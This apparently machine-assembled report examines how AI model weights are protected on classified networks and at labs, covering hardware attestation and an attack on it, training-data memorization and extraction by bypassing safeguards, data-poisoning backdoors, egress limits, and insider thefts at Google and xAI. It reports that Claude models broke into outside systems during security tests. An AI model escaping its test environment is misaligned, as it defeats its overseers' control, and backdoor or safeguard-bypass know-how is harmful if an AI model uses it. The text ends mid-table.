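On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that the tools will run at Impact Levels 6 and 7, and that it wasn't clear how the department would use them. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced around the start of March, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*.

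| Deployment | Who holds the weights | Who can use the model | Who keeps the logs | Can the lab see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 at Los Alamos | Los Alamos, on Venado | Researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Claude Gov | The department, or its contractors and cloud providers | National security users on partner platforms | Undisclosed, but not Anthropic | No |
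| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Undisclosed | Pentagon users outside the intelligence agencies | Undisclosed | Partly, through classifiers and cleared staff |
| Other agreements of May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Agencies have some reason to keep these details from spies, but a lab could publish its rule, such as a minimum standard for any host of its weights, without naming any servers.

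### Which records protect which side

The lab and the agency need different records from the same machines.

| Measure | What it protects | Who needs the results |
|---|---|---|
| Access list for the weight file | The lab's weights, from agency staff and contractors | The lab and the host |
| Access lists for documents and prompts | The agency's data, from lab staff and from its own staff without the right clearance | The agency |
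| Log of reads and copies of the weight file | The lab's weights | The lab, which may be unable to see it |
| Log of prompts and answers | The agency's data, from its own insiders | The agency |
| Egress limit around the servers | Both | Both |

The log of weight-file copies is the difficult case because the host keeps it, but the lab has the most to lose if nobody reads it. The agency could export the log to the lab without any prompts. Even then, a log that recorded how often servers loaded the model might reveal a surge the night before a military operation, so someone would have to review it before it left the network.

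Using contractors increases the number of people a lab must monitor. The incident summary in OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that unauthorized users accessed Mythos through a third-party contractor in April 2026. It describes use of the model, not theft of the weights. A breach at a contractor that hosts the weights could be considerably more damaging.

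### Encryption in use and the question of who keeps the key

With encryption in use, which the SL5 draft calls for, a lab can rely less on administrators because only the chip decrypts the weights. The lab then needs to know that a genuine chip with approved software is asking for the decryption key. Hardware attestation provides this evidence in four steps:

1. The lab delivers the weights in encrypted form and puts the key on a separate key server.
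2. The machine that will run the model computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The key server sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number and the hash with a secret that the manufacturer built into it. An attacker can't reuse an old reply, because the number changes every time.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If both are in order, it releases the key in a form that only the attested machine can open.

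The agency benefits as well, because it can inspect the software in advance, for instance to confirm that it doesn't keep prompts, and then use the hash to check that the machine is running that version. When Google announced in 2025 that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres, Nvidia said its chips' encryption protected both the customer's prompts and Google's model.

On a classified network, the key server has to be on the same network as the machines, since they can't contact the lab. If the agency alone controls the server, it can add any program to the approved list, including one that writes out the weights. If the lab alone controls it, the lab can refuse to release the key the next time the machines restart. That would give the lab a kill switch, which Anthropic says it doesn't have and which NSPM-11 is meant to rule out.

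The lab and the agency could share control by both signing any change to the approved list, with no signature needed for an ordinary restart. This would let the lab protect its weights from altered software without giving it the power to stop a mission. None of the announcements describes such an arrangement.

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on this hardware that uses a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secrets that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and used them to defeat the checks on Nvidia's AI chips as well. The attack requires physical access to the server, which whoever hosts the weights already has. Encryption in use still makes theft harder for a dishonest administrator at a contractor, but it doesn't replace locked server racks and a second person in the room.

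### What Mythos found in classified systems

All these measures depend on the network they run on. In June 2026, a claim spread online that Mythos had broken into the NSA's classified systems. The claim began with Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source.

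The Associated Press report, which SecurityWeek carried, is more cautious. An unnamed US official said Mythos had identified weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. The test was part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives vetted organizations access to the model. The official added that finding the weaknesses didn't mean Mythos had exploited them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

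The Next Web (2026) pointed out that this was not an outside intrusion and that nobody had claimed any real system was compromised. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Shashank Joshi, the *Economist* editor whose post had spread the remark, said he had quoted Warner accurately but that the quote had lost its context as it circulated.

The evidence supports the claim that a government test with Mythos found weaknesses in sensitive systems, but not the claim that Mythos attacked the NSA. Warner's "broke into" could be accurate if testers let the model exploit the weaknesses it found, but then his account conflicts with the official's more careful one. Neither man has published a record of the test.

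A lab with weights on a classified network would most want to know what access Mythos had at the start. If it began with an ordinary user's account and crossed from one compartment to another, the access lists protecting a weight file may be weaker than they look. There is less cause for concern if it only found flaws in outdated software.

### Why training strains a compartment

In the deployments described so far, the model answers questions about classified documents but doesn't learn from them. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. The official expected these versions to be more accurate on certain tasks.

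Training would take place in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Defense Department would still own the data, and company staff with clearance would see it only in rare cases. The department planned to start by testing models trained on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The resulting models would be separate from the companies' ordinary ones, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

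This separation keeps secrets out of the public versions, but it doesn't stop them from passing between parts of the military, which worried security experts more.

Suppose an agency trains one model on data from two compartments. CEDAR holds reports from a foreign agent, and HARBOR holds intercepted messages. An analyst with access only to CEDAR asks when a certain ship will reach port, and the model gives a time that appeared only in a HARBOR intercept. The analyst has learned a HARBOR secret without opening a HARBOR file, so an investigator who later searches the HARBOR log for the source of a leak won't find the analyst's name.

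A document has a label and an access list, but training spreads its contents over billions of numbers, none of which belongs to a single compartment. The Bell-LaPadula rules imply that it is safe to label a model trained on data from two compartments, CEDAR and HARBOR, as {CEDAR, HARBOR} and let only people with access to both use it. With ten compartments, only people with access to all ten could use the model, and there may be hardly any.

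The merged file contains both the lab's original weights and the agency's secrets, so the lab can't take it back to its own systems and the agency can't freely pass it to another contractor. The reports describe who would own the data but not who would own the trained weights.

### How much models repeat

How serious this is depends on how much training text a model can repeat. Researchers have measured such repetition mainly with published books, because they can compare the model's output with the original.

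In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues gave models short passages from books and calculated the probability that they would continue them word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time. But most of the models had memorized little of most of the books.

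Even small probabilities matter because a user can ask more than once. A model that repeats a secret passage in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of repeating it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). The user still has to recognize the true answer among the wrong ones, which is easier with help from another source.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues recovered about 77% of the same novel, nearly verbatim, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3, without needing to bypass the models' safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% after they bypassed its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. An agency that trained one model on data from all its compartments and taught it to refuse improper requests would be relying on similar safeguards.

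Harry Potter is an extreme case because many copies and quotations circulate online, and models memorize repeated text more readily. An intelligence report might appear in the training data once. But a lab that adapts a model to a small classified collection may train on it several times, and the analyst needs only one fact from a report, not its exact wording. The book experiments don't measure how often a model would reveal such a fact in a paraphrase. Before mixing real compartments, the department could plant invented facts in its unclassified trial and count how many of them users can extract.

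### Separate models or retrieval that checks rights

An agency can avoid mixing compartments by training a separate model for each. The CEDAR model isn't trained on HARBOR documents, so it can't repeat them. But a model trained on only one compartment can't connect the agent's report with the intercepted message, even for an analyst who is allowed to read both. Covering every combination of ten compartments would take 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 models. The agency could instead train small add-ons to a shared model and load only those that match the user's rights. This takes less computing power than training whole models, but the agency would have to test whether separately trained add-ons work well together.

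Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When an analyst asks a question, the system checks their access rights, searches only the documents they may read, and gives the model the question and the relevant passages to use for that answer. If the analyst loses access to HARBOR, their next search leaves out HARBOR documents. The system can also log which documents contributed to each answer, so the HARBOR log works again.

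The system needs to check what the analyst may see before it searches, because a model given restricted material may reveal it even when instructed to withhold it. Saved conversations need labels too, or an answer based on HARBOR may later turn up in a search by a colleague who lacks access to it.

Brian Raymond, whose company Unstructured prepares documents for AI systems, argues in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* that retrieval can limit analysts to the information their jobs require. He has a commercial interest, and the article cites no measurements. In the same article, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that too much data creates security risks, while too little makes the tools less useful.

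The choice between retrieval and training depends on what the agency wants the model to learn. For facts in written reports, retrieval is easier to justify because the access lists still apply. Retrieval helps less if the model has to learn a skill, such as recognizing vehicles in an unfamiliar type of radar image. Training may then be worth the trouble, preferably on a single compartment or on data that all the model's users are allowed to see.

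### Signed data can still be harmful

An attacker can also plant something in the model during training. To detect tampering, a lab or agency can use a signed manifest, which lists every file in a dataset with a hash of its contents. The person responsible signs the list with a private key. Before training starts, software recomputes each hash and checks the signature.

A provenance log records a dataset's history, including who supplied each file, which programs cleaned it, and which models trained on it. In their May 2025 guidance on securing AI data, the NSA and partner agencies recommended keeping these records in a signed, append-only ledger.

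Together these records can show whose key signed the data and that the data hasn't changed since, but not that it was harmless when it arrived. For example, a manifest for DeepSeek R1's training data would have listed the text that Pliny the Liberator planted, with a valid hash.

A small amount of text planted in training data may be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents could do this. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment doesn't show that more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant.

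In a dataset of ten million documents, 250 is one in 40,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. Once somebody finds one, the provenance log shows who supplied it, what else came from the same supplier, and which models need retraining.

The government argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update, which was the Pentagon's remaining worry about the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no basis for suspecting that it would, and observed that many technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The court also noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with a baseline.

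Such tests could easily miss a backdoor that responds to one unusual phrase. A signature on the weight file wouldn't reveal it either, since a dishonest supplier would sign the poisoned file too. To look further, the department would need the training data, the code and the provenance log, which a lab is likely to keep in its most restricted compartments.

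## Anthropic's controls on model weights

In August 2023, nearly a year before Anthropic offered models to US intelligence agencies, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had begun compartmentalizing its research methods over the previous few months. The arrangement covered what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, which are changes to a model's design that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as extra chips. The company told people about a multiplier only if they needed to know, so only a very small group could leak all of them, though a larger group could leak one. Amodei compared this to how intelligence services and resistance cells operate.

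Some multipliers are as short as a one-line equation, so Amodei thought the best protection was to limit how many people knew them. He said a company of 1,000 people where everyone knew every secret was bound to have a leaker and a spy. By Nevo's arithmetic, even if each of the 1,000 had a 99.5% chance of keeping quiet, the chance of at least one leak would be above 99%.

Amodei was less confident about the weights. He wanted a successful attack on Anthropic to cost more than training a model from scratch, but admitted that it didn't yet. He accepted that training a leading model at the time cost on the order of $100 million. In RAND's classification of attackers, an OC4 operation has up to $10 million and couldn't fund an attack that expensive, but a leading state with up to $1 billion could. Amodei said that a state would succeed if stealing the weights were its top priority.

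### The ASL-3 measures of May 2025

Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without Anthropic's filters on dangerous answers, so ASL-3 also includes a security standard for the weights.

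Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main measures among more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, state a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Someone who has stolen an employee's password would still need the key and the second person's approval. Each request can also leave an audit record of the reason and the names of the requester and approver.

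Two-party authorization applies to employees, but the software that answers customers' questions also has to load the weights, at any hour and without human approval. An attacker could try to alter that software to copy the weights elsewhere. Anthropic therefore tightened its rules for changing sensitive code. Some changes need additional reviewers, authors must sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes.

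Staff computers run only programs on an approved list. This stops an employee from launching malware that arrives in an email, though Anthropic claims only that it blocks less sophisticated malware. The restriction does little against an attacker who uses a program already on the list.

Anthropic collects security logs in one place, analyses them automatically and raises alerts for unusual activity. It also sets traps for intruders, and in 2024 it planned to include fake model weights that nobody would have a legitimate reason to open. The 2025 report doesn't state how often Anthropic reviews the logs or whether administrators can edit them, so an outsider can't tell how well the logs would work against an administrator with access like Snowden's.

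About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the company's 5–10% target range. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements. The first item on Anthropic's list of remaining work was reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but the company didn't publish how many there were.

### Which attackers ASL-3 leaves out

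The standard's goal is to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, and it specifies which attackers count.

| Attacker | Within the standard? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies | Yes |
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | No |
| State programme using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
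| State programme aimed specifically at Anthropic, including through an insider | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new attack methods | No |

Anthropic calls an employee without access to these systems a "basic" insider risk and one who has access, or can request it, a "sophisticated" one. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to access rather than skill, and it covers everyone who can request the weights through two-party authorization. The approval step may well stop a dishonest employee in this group, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls as a whole would. RAND's SL3 is more demanding here than Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3, since SL3 is meant to stop insiders too.

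Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated the standard. According to Anthropic's version history, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, including the employees best placed to copy the model weights. Anthropic described the change, which affected only a footnote, as a minor revision.

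Anthropic left out the strongest states because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is reasonable for weapons, since these states have their own weapons scientists. It is less convincing for a state that wants the model for its own AI programme or for espionage, and a company that supplies defence and intelligence agencies is an obvious target for states with either aim.

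Companies that host Anthropic's models must have controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including audit logs and an approval process for access. Anthropic would find it hard to check these controls for Claude Gov because it has no further role after handing over the model.

### How long a theft takes under an egress limit

Anthropic considered its egress limit the most unusual of the new controls. The basic calculation is the one behind the SL5 draft's bandwidth cap:

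T = S / R

Here T is the time the copy takes, S is the file size in bits, and R is the rate at which the thief can send data. The two-terabyte weight file from the earlier examples contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At 10 megabits per second, copying it takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing each weight to four bits, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality. If the network has several exits, each with its own cap, the thief can also send a different part of the file through each. The table combines both methods for a hypothetical network with five exits.

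| What the thief copies | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight file, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| Same file at four bits per weight | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| Four-bit file through five exits | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9 days |
| Training recipe, 50 KB | 0.0004 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

A lab that caps the data leaving through each exit without counting the exits may greatly overestimate its protection, so the cap should apply to the total across all exits.

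A cap on outgoing data must leave room for legitimate traffic. If a lab sends customers 10 million tokens per second at four bytes each, the cap must be at least 320 megabits per second, and a thief could copy out the full file at that rate in about 14 hours. But using the whole connection would cut off the customers, and somebody would notice. If the thief instead hid the copy among customer traffic, using only 5% of the capacity to avoid an alert, it would take about 11.6 days.

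Whether these times are long enough depends on how quickly the lab notices a theft. If staff review the logs once a week and always recognize a theft in progress, unexplained outbound traffic must stay below about 26 megabits per second to keep the full file from getting out between reviews, or 6.6 for the four-bit version. A lab that reviews its logs continuously can allow much more traffic with the same protection, so faster monitoring can partly make up for a looser cap.

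Anthropic hasn't published its rate limits on outgoing data. In May 2025 it called the controls preliminary and expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone detected the attempt, so they presumably weren't that low yet. Limiting outgoing data had already helped in another way, because the company had to find out what was leaving its systems and why.

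A compute multiplier that fits on one line would leave even faster than the recipe in the last row.

### Plans and recommendations in the 2026 policy

Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to upgrade its safeguards when a model crossed capability thresholds, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and separated what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

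Anthropic plans to keep its own protections for model weights at least as strong as ASL-3, but its recommendations go further. It thinks developers will probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models can significantly help expert teams create new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends the same level for models that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. At that stage, it also recommends that no insider, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require strong internal compartments, controls or monitoring.

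Anthropic's plan for that stage includes research into much stronger security and an "eyes on everything" system, an audit trail that would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Controls strong enough to constrain the company's own leaders appear only as a recommendation, and Anthropic explains in its policy that it can't commit unconditionally to following the recommendations on its own.

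In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the new version of the policy as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. Anthropic acknowledges part of this by describing its security goals in the policy as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Public targets with dates can still be useful if the company honestly reports missing them, and there is some record of whether it does.

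### Dates in the security roadmap

The targets are in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company publishes with sensitive details removed. As of 19 October 2026, two of them mattered most for the weights:

- by 1 January 2027, central records of all critical AI development, with AI analysis of those records
- by 1 July 2027, a "strong majority" of a list of improvements meant to harden internal systems against theft and tampering

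In the same roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. Its target date for hardening is several months later. If both dates are right, the company could have such a model before it finishes the work meant to protect it.

Anthropic has also tested what extreme security would involve. According to its *Previous goals*, a study of isolated networks was due on 15 May 2026, but ten days before the deadline the company postponed it to 30 September so that staff could work on the general hardening first. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow people down, and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done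 less on physical security.

A second project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This guards against an intruder who secretly modifies the model, but not one who copies it. To build a prototype, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all the text that its models exchange internally, which revealed one harmless fault.

Anthropic has published much less about its methods. In October 2024 it planned to protect training techniques, among other assets, with several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. The ASL-3 report doesn't mention clearance levels, but says that protection for assets other than weights is part of a wider security programme. In February 2026 the company listed "an attempt to identify our most valuable algorithmic IP" as a possible research project, then chose the two projects above instead. It may have pursued the idea elsewhere,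 but the fact that it considered the project suggests that, two and a half years after Amodei's interview, Anthropic didn't have a complete list of the methods most worth protecting.

### The hardening that began in April 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on 31 August, after Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Most of the internal security work it describes was older. In early April, the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using so many autonomous agents that the existing access controls and monitoring were no longer suitable.

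Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

One result was that fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, though Anthropic gave no numbers. The two-party rule of 2025 had already made employees' permission to access the weights temporary, so the later reduction suggests that some accounts could still enter the surrounding systems without asking each time. Some of those accounts may have been the automated ones that load the model, and others may have reached only customer data.

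The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This complements an egress limit, because a thief must find an approved exit before the limit on it matters. Internal services now must verify each other's identity, so an intruder on one machine can't simply pose as a trusted program to another. Better monitoring of individual machines shows unusual behaviour as it happens.

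Anthropic acknowledged that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where it had mostly reviewed only a sample of records after the tests. The models got out through a third party's misconfigured test environment, without needing to defeat Anthropic's own security.

The policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the August edition, which disclosed that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The weights of an unreleased model may be the company's most attractive target for a rival state, and Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 would stop such a state from taking them.

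### Cathedral's route through business software

In early October 2026, Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. The intrusion was part of a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *The Washington Post* published the story on 26 October, based on Cathedral's own report.

According to Inc. Russia, which relayed the *Post*'s account, Anthropic said Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. They then turned to programs from outside suppliers that Anthropic, like many companies, uses for sales and administration. Cathedral's AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find flaws in those programs and a way in.

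The two companies disagree about how much this exposed.

| Question | Cathedral's claim | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents reach? | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages, some about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners |
| Did they reach weights or source code? | No public claim that they did | No |
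| Did Cathedral follow the rules? | It kept access to data to a minimum | It failed to disclose all its activity |
| How serious was it? | A national security concern | Cathedral exaggerated the implications |

Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm the kinds of information on Cathedral's list. The claim about Slack therefore rests on Cathedral's report, which has not been published in full. Cathedral has an interest in making the intrusion sound alarming, since it sells security services to the US government and was founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Anthropic has an interest in playing it down. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Post* and thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

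In a statement quoted by TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said its monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access "the same day". It is unclear whether that was the day of the alert or of the report. The statement also implies that some activity was not flagged before the report. Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral left things out suggests that the company could later compare the report with its own records. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it kept the affected services off until their suppliers had fixed them.

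Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes each AI lab as two companies, one that closely guards its models and another that pays salaries and chats on Slack with the same tools as any ordinary business. The distinction is useful, but the intrusion is only weak evidence about how well the weights are protected. Nobody has reported that Cathedral tried to get from the business systems to the weights, so the fact that it didn't reach them doesn't show that two-party authorization or the egress limit would have stopped it.

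Infobae attributes the weak security on the business side to competition, since securing sales software takes time away from developing the next model. But Anthropic reassigned 150 engineers, which suggests it was willing to devote resources to security. More likely, it focused mainly on its own infrastructure and left gaps in software that other companies wrote.

If Cathedral's account of Slack is right, the gap matters most for algorithmic insights, because researchers discuss experiments in chat and an egress limit does not protect those messages. Amodei's need-to-know rule could still have limited the loss if staff discussed each compute multiplier only in a channel restricted to people working on it, and if the agents had not gained an administrator's view of all channels. Neither company has disclosed which channels the agents could read or whether any message contained a method.

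## Copied files at Google and xAI: what the logs showed

An insider already has an account, whereas Cathedral had to find a way into Anthropic's systems. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for almost a year, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. Elon Musk's AI company xAI accuses one of its early engineers, Xuechen Li, of copying files three days before he resigned in July 2025. Logs recorded the copying in both cases. Google took 19 months to find the first of Ding's uploads, and xAI says it took 17 days to find Li's copying.

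### What Ding's job let him read

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that manages it, and the AI models that run on it.

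Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets he took into seven categories. Three concern TPUs, Google's own AI chips; two concern its GPU systems; and two concern a custom network card. The secrets explain how to build and run the machines that train a model, so they come closest to the algorithmic insights discussed in earlier sections. They didn't include model weights or training data.

The GPU documents fell within Ding's duties. His need for the internal specifications of a different chip is less clear, although someone who writes software for a mixed data centre may have reason to consult them. His employment agreement forbade copying any of this material to a personal account.

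Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about how closely Google guarded the documents. According to the indictment, only employees whose work related to the subject could open them. The defence told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Both claims could be partly true if Google restricted only some of the documents. Its protection of the others would have been close to RAND's ISL1, where any employee can open any team's repository.

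The defence argued that Google had failed to take the reasonable measures that trade-secret law requires, but the jury convicted Ding. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers later argued the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven, which would leave 15.

### Copy, paste, export

Google had data loss prevention software that monitored and logged some transfers out of its network. It also logged uploads to storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox.

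From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, Ding copied the contents of confidential documents into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that the copying and pasting removed information that identified Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*).

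DLP software commonly recognizes a file by a label or by a hash of its contents. A new PDF made from a note has no label, and its hash doesn't match that of any protected file, even if the text is identical. Software that compared the text might have caught it. The file tainting that RAND recommends at ISL4 might also have caught it, because in principle it would have marked the note as soon as Ding pasted into it.

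Blocking or flagging every upload from a work laptop to a personal account would have been simpler than checking what was in the PDF. Such a rule may be awkward at Google, because it sells cloud storage and its staff presumably send data to Google Cloud all day.

Prosecutors have given several figures for how much he took. They first cited more than 500 confidential files and later more than 1,000 unique ones, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In their opening statement, they said he had transferred over 14,000 files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). After the verdict, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google engineer found guilty* cited more than 2,000 pages. These figures count different things, and only the 105 documents were at issue as trade secrets.

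### An affidavit instead of a search

Google first caught Ding after he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. Google had detected the upload by 8 December, when an investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and had permanently deleted everything from Google.

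Google seems to have accepted this without searching his earlier activity. It did not find the uploads from 2022 and 2023 until three weeks later, in records it already had.

During those three weeks, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and resigned on 26 December. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the download took place less than two weeks before he left Google, which means he had already signed the affidavit.

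The inquiry reopened around 29 December, when Google learned from a source other than its logs that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing the month before as chief executive of Zhisuan, a start-up he had founded. Google cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, which showed the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. A week later it used a warrant to open his personal accounts and found more than 1,000 confidential files in the first one.

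Google's badge records wrongly placed Ding at his California office on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. A former intern had scanned his badge for him, and Google discovered this only by watching footage from the entrance. Google's security system compares badge scans with login locations and alerts staff if one person appears to be in two places. It isn't public whether it raised an alert about Ding that week.

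### Verdict, partial acquittal and sentence

The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

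The dates of the uploads mattered to this ruling. Ding had copied the trade secrets by spring 2023, but he did not give the presentation citing Chinese government policy or apply to a state-sponsored talent programme until November and December. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as writing that by then Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". An exact record of when someone copied a file can therefore help the defence too.

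On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for a systematic theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today.

Ding is appealing, MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

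### Seventeen days at xAI

Li's case is civil, and most of what is known about it comes from xAI, which is suing him. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and helped develop Grok, its AI model. He had access to and responsibility for components across all of xAI's technology. He sold about $7 million of his shares in the summer of 2025 and accepted a job at OpenAI.

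| Date in 2025 | Event, according to xAI | Days since the copying |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Li receives the last of the share money and copies files from his work laptop to personal storage | 0 |
| 28 July | He resigns | 3 |
| 1 August | On his last day, he certifies that he has returned all company material | 7 |
| 11 August | xAI finds the copying in a routine log review and emails him a demand to return the data | 17 |
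| 28 August | xAI sues | 34 |

The logs came from software meant to detect and prevent this kind of copying. It is unclear from the complaint whether the software raised an alert on 25 July that nobody read, or only stored a record for the next review. More staff could fix the problem of unread alerts, but if the software only stored a record, it would need an automatic rule.

xAI also alleges that Li deleted his browser history and system logs, renamed the files and compressed them. If so, he didn't manage to erase the security software's record.

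The complaint describes xAI's security as industry-leading. The company ran background checks and trained its staff, and its internal baseline was the third revision of SP 800-171, the NIST rules for protecting sensitive government data on a supplier's network. A lab that adopts such a baseline may still fail to stop an engineer from copying files to personal storage.

### What Li reportedly admitted, and what the court found

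| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Allegation | Li copied trade secrets, lied when he left, and withheld the password to the account that mattered most |
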